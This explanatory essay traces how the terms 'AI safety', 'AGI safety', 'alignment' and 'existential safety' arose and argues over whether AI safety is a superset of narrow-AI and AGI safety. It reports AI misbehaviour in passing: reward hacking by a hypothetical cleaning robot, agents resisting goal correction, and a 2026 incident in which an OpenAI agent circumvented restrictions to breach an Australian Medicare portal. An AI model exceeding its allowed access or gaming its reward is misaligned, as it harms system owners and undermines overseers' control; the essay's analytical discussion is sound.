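# Whether "AI safety" should cover both AGI safety and narrow-AI safety, and what the choice of name means for funding

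## What do the terms mean, and where did they come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the field of research, engineering and policy that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. People in and around the field disagree about what the name covers. Some apply it to any effort to stop AI systems from hurting people, including work on self-driving cars, biased classifiers and chatbots. Others reserve it, often without saying so, for efforts to prevent catastrophes caused by machines more capable than humans. The definition affects who counts as a safety researcher and which projects a safety budget can fund.

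An early grant programme shows how different the projects called "AI safety" can be. On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, announced awards to 37 research teams. The entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, put up about $7 million. The announcement's headline was *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

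Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford University, was among the winners, with a recommended $250,000 for *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents*. A self-driving car has to estimate the probability that a pedestrian will cross or that another car will change lanes. Exact methods don't work on large problems, while approximate methods do but usually can't guarantee how far off their answers may be. Ermon proposed methods that would work on large problems and still guarantee how accurate each answer is.

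Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) won an award for work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Since no such system existed, Fallenstein planned to build toy models. Fallenstein compared this to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 toy model of a multistage rocket, written long before anyone built one. One of Fallenstein's models was of an agent with no incentive to resist when its programmers try to correct errors in its goals.

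The label "AI safety" came from the funder. Neither project summary uses the phrase. Ermon wrote about the reliability and safety of autonomous agents, and Fallenstein wrote about the "AI alignment problem". The same programme also funded a study of AI's economic effects and another of human control over weapons, so it is unclear what work a funder offering money for "AI safety" would support.

### Kinds of system and kinds of concern

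A narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small range of tasks, such as steering a car or screening job applications. It can still outperform people at its task. The program AlphaGo played the board game Go better than the best humans but could do nothing else. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as skill at intellectual tasks across at least the range a human can manage. For example, a single AGI system could draft a contract, diagnose a faulty engine and teach itself a new branch of chemistry about as well as people who do those things. Superintelligence, a term associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain.

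General-purpose AI is a system that does many kinds of task, whether or not it counts as AGI. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) gives the language model GPT-3 as an example. Developers had often trained earlier language models for one job, such as translation or judging the sentiment of a text, and those models did badly at anything else. GPT-3 could add numbers, summarise documents, answer questions and write poems, and users only had to change the text they typed in to switch tasks. General-purpose systems don't fit a division of the field into narrow systems, such as those in cars, and superintelligence, because a chatbot is not narrow and its makers may not believe that it is AGI.

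Existential risk describes a kind of harm, whatever system causes it. Bostrom (2002) defined it as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and AI Impacts follows this definition. Human extinction is the clearest example, but a world in which people survive and permanently lose all say over their future would also qualify. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) think AI could conceivably cause extinction without ever reaching human-level or fully general intelligence. If they are right, "AGI safety" and "AI existential safety" are overlapping but different subjects, because the first term refers to a type of machine and the second to a type of outcome.

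Alignment, in its usual technical sense, means getting an AI system to do what some person or institution wants. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch, then a researcher at Berkeley, distinguishes two versions: intent alignment, where the system tries to do what people want, and impact alignment, where it succeeds. A system can have an ability and still not use it when asked. GPT-3 could translate "apple" into French if the user typed the start of a list of translated fruit for it to continue, but it did not follow a plain instruction until further training made it respond to requests.

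AI ethics concerns the principles that developers and systems should follow. A standard example is a hiring tool that marks applicants down for their race or sex. Critch and Krueger include fairness, accountability and transparency in AI ethics, and say that people often leave such problems out of "AI safety" because they do not directly threaten anyone's body or property.

### Harm, risk and cause

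Safety engineers typically define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, most simply by multiplying the two. Suppose a vehicle fault has a one in ten chance each year of killing one person, and another failure has a one in a million chance each year of killing a million people. The expected deaths per year are 0.1 for the fault and one for the rarer failure, so the rarer failure is the larger risk. A critic can object that the one in ten may come from accident records while the one in a million is a guess, and much of the disagreement over AI safety is about how much weight such guesses deserve.

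Severity also changes how reliable a system has to be. Critch imagines an operation that happens a million times, such as a person delegating a task to an AI system, and that must never lead to a particular outcome, such as extinction. To be even 55% confident that all million operations will be safe, we need each one to be safe with a probability of about 99.99994%, because 0.9999994 raised to the millionth power is roughly 0.55.

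Another way to sort harms is by cause. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) reports a scheme that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published in 2023. Accidents are failures or unexpected behaviour, such as a self-driving car crashing. Misuse is deliberate, such as using a text generator to spread misinformation. Structural harms come from changes in social, political or economic life that no single failure or bad actor explains, such as the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by widespread false news. The institute added upstream harms, such as poor working conditions for the people who help make an AI product.

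Each of these causes can apply to more than one type of system. A car can have an accident and so, in Fallenstein's sense, can a superintelligence whose goals are slightly wrong. The causes also don't show where ethics ends and safety begins. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists a discriminatory hiring algorithm as an accident, alongside the car crash, but according to Critch and Krueger, many researchers would not call such an algorithm a safety problem.

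One set is a subset of another, its superset, if everything in the first also belongs to the second. Dogs, for example, are a subset of mammals. If AGI safety is a subset of AI safety, then every AGI safety project is an AI safety project, though some AI safety projects, like Ermon's, are not about AGI. A 2017 proposal would define the terms this way, with narrow-AI safety as the other named part of AI safety. Critch accepts this logic for existential safety, which he calls literally a special case of AI safety, since avoiding existential risk is a special case of avoiding risk. However, we can't infer from the subset relation how large the part is, how much it matters, or whether people who work on it have anything to learn from the rest.

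### Safety before AI

Engineers had a settled meaning for "safety" long before anyone applied the word to AI. Fearnley and Habli start from the dominant industry definition: a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. International standards embody this definition. IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems on which safety depends, and ISO 26262 adapts that standard to road vehicles.

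A system can meet this definition while still posing some risk, which is usually impossible to eliminate. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that decision differs between industries and involves value judgements as well as measurement. Safety also depends on context, so engineers certify a system for a stated use and setting. In many industries the maker must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for that use. The practice began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago.

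Ermon's project fits this tradition well, apart from one technical difficulty. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that software safety engineering assumes humans wrote the rules a system follows. A machine-learning system learns its rules in training and stores them as numbers that nobody can readily interpret, so an engineer cannot check them line by line.

Biased hiring falls outside the engineers' definition, at least as a core concern. Fearnley and Habli put existential risk outside it too, and describe both as cases of "concept creep", a psychologist's term for the gradual widening of words that concern harm. Their exclusion of extinction is open to doubt, because the death of everyone is a harm to human health and the older definition sets no upper limit on severity. Their case is better for the other half of existential risk, the permanent loss of human agency or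 potential, which no engineering standard was written to cover. They take no position on whether the widening has been good overall.

### From "Friendly AI" to "AI safety"

Concern about superhuman machines developed separately from safety engineering and under other names. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. The institute at first planned to build advanced AI itself. Yudkowsky called this goal "Friendly AI", meaning a system whose actions are on the whole benevolent and beneficial to humanity. The institute gradually shifted its focus from building such a system to the dangers of advanced AI, but Burden et al. could not establish when.

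Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In his best-known illustration, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips turns the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory and fends off anyone who tries to stop it. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a wide audience. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" was already in use by 2014; Critch and Krueger cite a 2007 volume by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin for it. "AGI safety" naturally combines "AGI" with "safety", and it is hard to identify who used it first. By 2020 Critch was writing of "AGI-safety-oriented groups" at the companies DeepMind and OpenAI and at MIRI without explaining the expression.

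"AI safety" became the common label around 2015. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI and issued an open letter, signed by many leading AI researchers, on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". The letter prompted Elon Musk to give $10 million. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Future of Life Institute grant*, saw the resulting call for proposals as a step for "the nascent field of AI safety research". The institute still officially described the programme as "robust and beneficial" at the time, but its website now lists it as the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*.

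Some of the 2015 grantees already used the new phrase in its restricted sense. Owen Cotton-Barratt began his project by asking which work would most reduce harm from superintelligent AI, and promised advice on what "the AI safety community should be funding", meaning the community around superintelligence.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, did the most to give the phrase "AI safety" a technical meaning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about accidents in machine-learning systems. They defined an accident as a case where a designer had some objective in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They noted that public discussion often referred to reducing accident risk as "AI safety", and did not claim to have coined the term.

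They described five problems, with an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the example throughout:

- negative side effects, as when the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room;
- reward hacking, as when a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess disables its own vision;
- scalable oversight, since the robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones but cannot ask the owner about every object;
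- safe exploration, since the robot may try out mopping strategies but must not try a wet mop in an electrical outlet;
- distributional shift, since habits learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The problems are grouped by where the design goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer writes the wrong objective function, the formula that scores the system's behaviour. Oversight is a problem when the designer knows the right objective but it is impractical to check it often. Exploration and distributional shift cause problems even with the right objective, because the system has learned too little or has learned from the wrong data.

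Amodei and colleagues discuss how to keep a robot from causing harmful side effects. An obvious remedy is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, in proportion to *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the present state of the world *s*ᵢ and the starting state *s*₀. But a robot with this penalty would also resist changes that other people make, or that happen naturally. A better version compares the present state with the one that would have come about had the robot done nothing. However, "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly goes limp while carrying a heavy box could cause harm. Amodei and colleagues hoped that a good solution would carry over from one task to another, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Little in the argument depends on how intelligent the robot is, so it could interest readers concerned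 about factory robots as well as those concerned about Bostrom's paperclips.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) says little about superintelligence. It argues that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking extreme scenarios, and that invoking them can lead to speculation that lacks precision, as critics had complained. The paper strongly supports work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but treats these as a different class of problem. Its "AI safety" therefore covers a broad range of systems but only one cause of harm, accidents. Later writers questioned that restriction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problems to real cases and looks for aspects of them that the 2016 scheme neglects.

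### Was the broad name a bid for respectability?

David Krueger co-wrote ARCHES with Critch and was a founding research director of the UK government's AI Safety Institute. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (2026), he describes the adoption of the name "AI safety" around 2015 as "an effort to legitimize AI x-safety [existential safety] by broadening it" to include such things as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. He cites *Concrete Problems* as an example. Krueger, a participant, was writing a decade later and presents this as his own view. He names no person or meeting that made the decision.

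There was certainly a motive for using "AI safety" as a broad term. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016. In *Transcript* (2016), Conn recalled that researchers kept insisting that talks should stick to short-term issues, and that Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had likened worry about the long term to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that the subject's science-fiction image had deterred some academics. Later that year, Critch added that "AI safety" might seem useful for coalition-building.

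Dan Hendrycks published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021 with three colleagues, two of whom, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on *Concrete Problems*. In a later post, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that the 2021 paper addressed academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". This is good evidence that safety researchers fitted their framing to their audience, and the nearest thing to an admission of it. But the paper came out five years after *Concrete Problems*, so it doesn't show why anyone chose the name "AI safety".

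Dario Amodei gave a different account to Conn and the risk researcher Seth Baum in August 2016. He told them his interest began with systems that were accurate but brittle. A speech recogniser trained on clear, unaccented American voices failed badly on accents and background noise, and Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but he wanted a "middle space" between their distant scenarios and a scattered technical literature, where researchers could draw general lessons from existing or near-future systems. He later held, according to a summary in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), that the most valuable safety research also has substantial value for present-day problems.

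Amodei's interview doesn't refute Krueger, because someone looking for respectable cover might have said the same things. But Amodei thought the problems were the same, which is reason enough to frame them broadly without wanting cover. Krueger's account is therefore plausible as a description of how the broad name helped people worried about extinction, and some of them plainly saw the advantage. His explanation of why the name was adopted rests mostly on his own recollection.

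### "Alignment" and "AI existential safety"

Because "AI safety" was a broad term, people who cared mainly about superintelligence had no separate name for their concern. For a time they distinguished "long-term" from "short-term" safety. Krueger objects that this assumed the danger was far off, and that it grouped AI ethics with the engineering of self-driving cars, which have almost nothing to do with each other.

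"Alignment" was the more successful candidate. The earliest use Critch finds is in a 2002 conference paper by Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter, who do not appear to have been concerned with extinction. Present usage traces back to *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a 2014 research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein at MIRI. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) applied the word to learning systems and asked how to keep those systems' behaviour in line with their operators' interests. Krueger noted in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual term for technical work on existential risk, and that "AI alignment" had overtaken it as the more specific term.

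"Alignment" lost its specific meaning, a change that Krueger dates to GPT-3 in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. In Krueger's account, companies needed language models that followed instructions, and techniques from alignment research provided them, so "alignment" came to mean getting a language model to do what its makers want. *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* argues that the word now covers both the problem of aiming a system at a chosen goal and the problem of choosing a good one. The writer's Twitter polls split about evenly between two definitions, which is weak evidence but consistent with Krueger's account.

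Critch and Krueger put "existential safety" in the title of their 2020 report, and Critch defined it that November as preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction, or worse, in moral significance. One of his reasons for using the term was to avoid confusion with self-driving-car safety. This contemporary evidence supports Krueger's later claim that people promoted the term to fight the dilution of "AI safety". Burden et al. adopted Critch's definition almost word for word. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) instead uses Bostrom's wording, and counts as relevant any research that analyses the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, or which work would make one less likely.

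Meanwhile, people continued to use "AI safety" in both broader and narrower senses. Hendrycks and his colleagues had already extended it to the monitoring of AI systems and to the wider setting in which people use them. The discussion paper for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit included bias and disruption to labour markets as well as misuse and loss of control. That same year, the European Network for AI Safety described the field as protecting humanity from uncontrollable AI. The training organisation BlueDot Impact warns newcomers in *What is AI alignment?* that the phrase sounds like preventing accidents but often has an unstated focus on something more drastic. Catherine Olsson, a machine-learning engineer, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI safety is "definitely not one field" and is, if anything, a community of people who like the phrase.

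Staff at the British government's institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, used "AI safety" in both senses. When Krueger arrived as a research director, he found that Yarin Gal, who held the same post, accepted the label "AI safety" for himself but not "AI existential safety".

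## Does it make sense to treat AI safety as a superset of AGI safety and narrow-AI safety?

The proposal to treat AI safety as a superset came out of an argument about the phrase "AI risk". In October 2017, Lee Sharkey published *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. Sharkey urged people worried about catastrophe from AI to talk less about "AI risk" and more about "AI accidents". The superset proposal was made in the comments, in reply to a reader who wanted to keep AI safety and AGI safety separate.

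### "AI risk" and "AI accidents"

Sharkey found people using "AI risk" in three ways:

- as a count noun, where "an AI risk" is any one of the dangers from AI, such as an accident, deliberate misuse, or mass unemployment from automation that works as intended;
- as a mass noun, meaning some amount of danger from AI whatever its source, as in "this law would reduce AI risk";
- as a name for one danger in particular, a catastrophic AI accident.

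Sharkey objected only to using "AI risk" for catastrophic accidents, because that gives a general name to a specific thing. Sharkey linked to examples from the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, Open Philanthropy and others, but added that accurate uses were more common.

Sharkey thought that using "AI risk" inaccurately, to mean extinction risk, made people seem to disagree more than they did. Suppose a researcher finds superintelligence far-fetched but cares about car crashes and biased software. If asked whether "AI risk" in that sense is worrying, the researcher will say no, and may then seem to oppose safety work in general. Newcomers who hear "AI risk" picture a malicious machine from a film and stop listening.

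Sharkey took the definition of an accident from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The post's examples are a car crash where the algorithm was at fault, a household robot that cooks the cat when told to "Cook something for dinner", court software that has inadvertently learned to be racist, the "Flash Crash" of 2010 (when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes), and Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. An accident in this sense can be any size, so sceptics and worriers could agree that accidents matter and disagree only about how large they can get.

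Sharkey also argued that engineers talk about preventing car accidents and bridge collapses, and that it would be strangely vague to say they work on "car risk". Sharkey hoped that government discussions of AI accidents would include the largest ones by default, so that no junior official would have to risk ridicule by bringing up extinction.

### Testing the disputed sentence

One reader asked to keep AI safety and AGI safety separate because "AI Safety may not help much with AGI Safety". Sharkey replied that AI safety "should be a superset of both AGI safety and narrow-AI safety", because otherwise we get sentences like the reader's, which contradict how people use the term. The exchange also covered which name would bring AGI safety more money, but Sharkey's argument about usage doesn't depend on that.

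Whether the reader's sentence is contradictory depends on what "AI safety" means. If the term covers AGI safety, narrow-AI safety and possibly other work, the sentence literally means that a field may not help much with one of its own parts. This is like saying that medicine may not help much with heart surgery. Because heart surgery is part of medicine, a listener would assume the speaker meant the rest of medicine.

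If AI safety consists of exactly AGI safety and narrow-AI safety, the sentence is just as odd but easier to correct. The rest of AI safety is then narrow-AI safety, so the reader must have meant that. The correction is less certain if the field contains anything else. "The rest of AI safety" might then include work on chatbots, and saying that all of this may not help is a bigger claim.

The sentence needs no correction if "AI safety" means only narrow-AI safety, which is evidently how the reader was using it. But that definition puts MIRI and Bostrom outside AI safety, and Sharkey was right that this clashed with common usage in 2017.

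Finally, some people use "AI safety" as a synonym for AGI safety, although this turns the sentence into "AGI safety may not help much with AGI safety", which nobody would say. For example, a regular forum thread for beginners, *All AGI safety questions welcome*, directs them to a website that offers a single point of access to "AI Safety" and has a mascot to teach them about "AGI Safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the broad definition of AI safety is in tension with how researchers and organisations talk, since they tend to describe the field's goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems.

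Sharkey's post uses "AI safety" in more than one way. It describes AI safety work as reducing the risk of accidents of any size, but its "AI safety community" is a small, cohesive group concerned mainly with catastrophe. This inconsistency weakens the appeal to current usage. Such usage is fairly good evidence against limiting "AI safety" to narrow-AI safety, but it doesn't show whether the term covers both fields or is a synonym for AGI safety.

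The superset definition doesn't quite make the reader's sentence a contradiction either. "AGI safety" can mean a field of work or the goal of safe AGI. A pessimist could coherently hold that the whole field, including MIRI, may not do much to achieve that goal, and could say so in exactly the reader's words.

Sharkey's definition lets the reader say more clearly that "narrow-AI safety may not help much with AGI safety". This is a factual claim, and no definition can settle it. Whether Ermon's methods for reliable probability estimates would help anyone correct a superintelligence's goals depends on the methods and on the superintelligence. The reader was also unsure, writing in the same comment that learning to handle problems with ordinary AI might help with AGI. Sharkey corrected the reader's wording but did not resolve the worry.

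### Six cases

We can test whether AGI safety and narrow-AI safety together cover the field, as the superset definition implies, by trying to place particular harms in them. The table sorts six cases by how general the system is and how severe the harm is. Five are kinds of harm, and the sixth is a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal.

| Case | Generality of the system | Severity of the harm | Named part that covers it |
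|---|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car crashes | Narrow | Injury or a few deaths | Narrow-AI safety |
| A hiring classifier is biased | Narrow | Lost jobs, perhaps for many applicants | Narrow-AI safety, if bias is a safety problem |
| Someone misuses a protein-design model | Disputed | Possibly catastrophic | Narrow-AI safety by system, AGI safety by harm |
| A chatbot worsens a user's mental health | General-purpose | Serious for that user | Neither, easily |
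| An agent breaches the Medicare portal | General-purpose | Minor | Neither, easily |
| A superintelligence pursues the wrong goal | Beyond human range | Possibly extinction | AGI safety |

The car and the superintelligence are easy to categorize. The hiring classifier is also a narrow system, and the only doubt is whether unfair treatment is the sort of harm AI safety covers. Sharkey would count it, given the example of racist court software.

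How general an AI system is depends partly on how finely we divide up its tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts models that predict the structures of diverse classes of molecules as general-purpose, because users can adapt them to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing cyclic peptides (ring-shaped chains of amino acids). Most people would call a protein-design model narrow, though, because it can't drive a car or draft a letter.

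Somebody might use a biological AI tool to help make a toxin or a pathogen, and a catastrophe of this kind would not require AGI. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the larger report, states that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse, though that potential is a long way from a working weapon.

The chatbot case is harder to establish. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show increased loneliness and less social contact. However, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *„Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari”*, the same report found no clear evidence that chatbots cause mental health problems. Vulnerable people may just use them more. Antena 3 also gives an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of users, or 1,500 per million, show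 high emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If even a few of them come to serious harm because of the chatbot, the total harm could exceed that of many car crashes and still be far smaller than an existential catastrophe.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which an agent, a model that can take actions on a computer, had the ordinary research task of looking up public spending on medicines. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that on 18 June the agent could not get some of the information it requested, so it circumvented the restrictions and reached the internal infrastructure behind a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It wrote files to an internal server, though the public doesn't know what was in them. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the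 agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names but no individual's private data.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports what could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while searching for "misaligned model activity" and notified the Australian government on 10 September. Few people would put this in the same category as a car crash, even though the crash might do far more damage. The agent got around a barrier without authorisation, and AGI safety researchers worry about more capable systems doing the same.

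This failure was a malfunction under Bengio and colleagues' definitions, because the system did not operate as its developer intended. Based on the public account, it looks like misalignment. It was not loss of control as they define it, which requires systems to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

### High capability and catastrophic harm

The term "AGI safety" combines two ideas, a highly capable machine and a catastrophic outcome, but the cases show that one can occur without the other. A protein-design model might contribute to a catastrophe without being generally intelligent. The Medicare agent could do many kinds of tasks but did little direct damage.

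Suppose an AGI can do any office job about as well as a person. A company uses it to screen job applications, and it marks women down. If AGI safety means preventing harm from a type of machine, then fixing this is AGI safety, though hardly anyone who uses the term is thinking of cases like this. Defining AGI safety as preventing catastrophe would exclude the hiring problem and include the misused protein-design model. The superset relation holds under either definition, since AI safety includes all of this work. But a funder who sets money aside for "AGI safety" would support different projects depending on the definition.

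The severity of a single system's risks is also hard to judge. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys attempts to classify the worst risks and finds their categories fairly subjective. One scheme it covers separates "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risk. In a decisive catastrophe, something like a superintelligence overwhelms humanity all at once. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as disinformation and the concentration of power build up and make each other worse until society can't recover. If accumulative catastrophe is possible, some work on apparently modest harms from narrow systems is also work on existential safety, and nobody could tell that by looking at one system alone.

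### Do the two parts make up the whole?

Chatbots and agents are the main difficulty with dividing AI safety into just AGI safety and narrow-AI safety. We could count them as narrow AI by defining "narrow" as everything short of AGI, but that stretches the word well beyond its usual meaning. Bengio and colleagues give playing chess and ranking search results as examples of what narrow AI does, and they contrast it with general-purpose AI.

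Stretching "narrow" to cover the most capable chatbots and agents of 2026 would also change the claim that narrow-AI safety may not help much with AGI safety. That claim is at least plausible for car software. For these chatbots and agents, it would mean that work on the nearest thing we have to AGI may teach us little about AGI. That might be true, but it is a much bolder claim and would need different evidence. The boundary would also depend on when a system counts as AGI, so if a model were announced to have qualified, a whole research programme would move from narrow-AI safety to AGI safety.

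In 2017 this gap was easy to miss because GPT-3 was three years away and most AI systems in use did one job. Even then, some safety work did not fit into exactly one of the two parts. The Flash Crash involved many trading programs acting on one another, so making each program safe separately might not have prevented it. A system for reporting AI incidents would be useful whether the incident involved a car or a superintelligence. It is therefore better to say that AI safety contains AGI safety and narrow-AI safety, and to allow for other parts and for work that belongs to several.

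The *International AI Safety Report* uses the name "AI safety" mainly for the missing category. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned the series, and more than 100 experts guided the second edition, published in February 2026. The report covers general-purpose AI and focuses on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This leaves out the software in most self-driving cars and any classifier built only for hiring. But the report is much broader than AGI safety, because it covers deepfakes, cyberattacks, job losses and AI's effect on people's ability to think for themselves, as well as loss of control.

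According to a footnote to the scope statement, the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. An official account of "AI safety" thus dropped four subjects in about a year. This is little evidence of a theoretical view about what the term should cover, because Bengio and colleagues don't argue that bias is not a safety problem. They explain that emerging risks are especially uncertain and that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, are assessing the broader concerns.

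The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. But the report also covers a group of "systemic" risks, such as unemployment, that could arise when nobody misuses a system and nothing breaks. A system could therefore be safe by the glossary's definition and still contribute to a harm that the report covers.

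### Which phrase causes more confusion?

Sharkey also wrote in the comments that "AI risk" makes it easier than "AI safety" does to confuse different areas of work. This has some merit, because "AI risk" in the general sense covers misuse and unemployment as well as accidents, so it groups together more dissimilar problems. When people use it to mean only catastrophic accidents, the same term refers to both the whole category and one part of it.

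"AI safety" has the same fault whenever people use it to mean AGI safety. Sharkey's own argument also supports the opposite conclusion. If "AI risk" makes listeners think of superintelligence, few will think it describes a project on robot collisions, whereas such a project fits easily under "AI safety". The reader in the comments thought "AI accidents" would be worse still, because robots are always crashing into things and, at a guess, 90% of robotics could count as accident prevention. Sharkey thought people were unlikely to confuse hardware accidents with AI accidents.

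The phrases "AI risk" and "AI safety" seem to mislead different audiences. Sceptics may not realise that "AI risk" includes car crashes, and newcomers may not realise that someone who says "AI safety" is talking about extinction. Sharkey gave examples of confusion but did not measure it. Another commenter suggested testing the phrases in a survey of AI researchers, but warned that respondents might approve of preventing "AI accidents" only because they had self-driving cars in mind.

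Specialists can't easily agree on what "AI risk" means either. In the discussion *AI risk is just a shorthand for “accidental technical AI risk”*, one participant wanted the term to include philosophical failures, as long as their consequences came about through AI. The participant was unsure where technical mistakes ended and philosophical ones began.

### Harm without malfunction

Some readers of Sharkey's post disliked the word "accident". One commenter argued that it suggests a one-time departure from a system's normal behaviour, whereas the fear about advanced AI is that the normal behaviour would be the problem. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, for instance, works as specified. On this view, nobody knows how to write a specification that a sufficiently capable system could safely follow exactly.

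This objection doesn't apply to Sharkey's definition, which requires that the harm be unintended and come from poor design but doesn't require a breakdown or a rare event. Sharkey also found a precedent in Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who warned in 1984 that we expose ourselves to "accidents and incidents" when we let servants choose how to carry out our wishes. The servants may misinterpret our goals, and we may not notice until it is too late.

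But Sharkey was recommending a word for its effect on listeners, so its everyday associations matter more than its definition. In a later discussion, one commenter said that "accident" sounds minor, like breaking a plate. *Proposal*, another forum post in favour of "accident risk", expresses the hope that listeners will think of industrial accidents and nuclear tests instead. Some probably would, but those examples still suggest something going wrong on a particular day.

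The Medicare breach fits Sharkey's definition well, since OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". It fits the everyday sense of "accident" less well, because the company's review found activity on several Australian government websites and services. ITPro adds that OpenAI had disclosed six other instances of misaligned behaviour a week earlier. If an agent tends to get around obstacles that block it from an answer, calling each breach an accident draws attention away from that tendency. The public evidence doesn't show how strong the tendency was.

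David Krueger objected more broadly in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, arguing that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. People who burn coal are neither having an accident nor trying to heat the planet, and companies might similarly build dangerous systems knowingly because their competitors are doing so. Sharkey accepted that not all catastrophic AI risks are accidents, and recommended the word only where it applied. Yet Sharkey's post also says that AI safety "seeks to reduce the risk of AI accidents". As a definition, that would include the car, the classifier and the paperclip maximiser, but exclude the person who uses a protein-design model to make a toxin. A superset meant to contain all work on preventing harm from AI can't be limited to accidents.

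## What are the arguments for one broad field?

Sharkey defended the superset definition mainly by appealing to how people already use "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding of Stanford University and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini of Rutgers University–Newark choose a definition by asking what we want the term to do. They defend the "Safety Conception", which counts research as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems.

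The Safety Conception covers more than accidents and applies to harms of any size, so a study of biased hiring software is AI safety research in the same sense as a study of how to keep control of a superintelligence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that people who study social harms and people who study catastrophes should work together far more, and that governments seeking advice on AI safety should hear from both.

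### The definition people profess and the one they use

Many AI safety researchers would probably accept the Safety Conception if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field often uses a different one in practice. Philosophers distinguish a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are applying, from its operative concept, which determines what they apply the word to. For example, the editors of a history journal have a broad manifest concept of history if they sincerely say that they welcome all kinds, but a narrow operative concept if they accept only papers about wars.

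The Catastrophic Conception is the view that AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find it in the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, which emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks", and on the welcome page of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers. The forum recommends an introduction to "AGI safety" by Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think "AGI safety" in that introduction is another name for the whole field. They oppose any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever it is called.

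This selection of mission statements and introductions shows that some people use the narrower concept, but it can't show how common that use is. Rapid progress has also led people in the safety community to focus on risks that could emerge within five to ten years, according to participants at a workshop reported by Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI.

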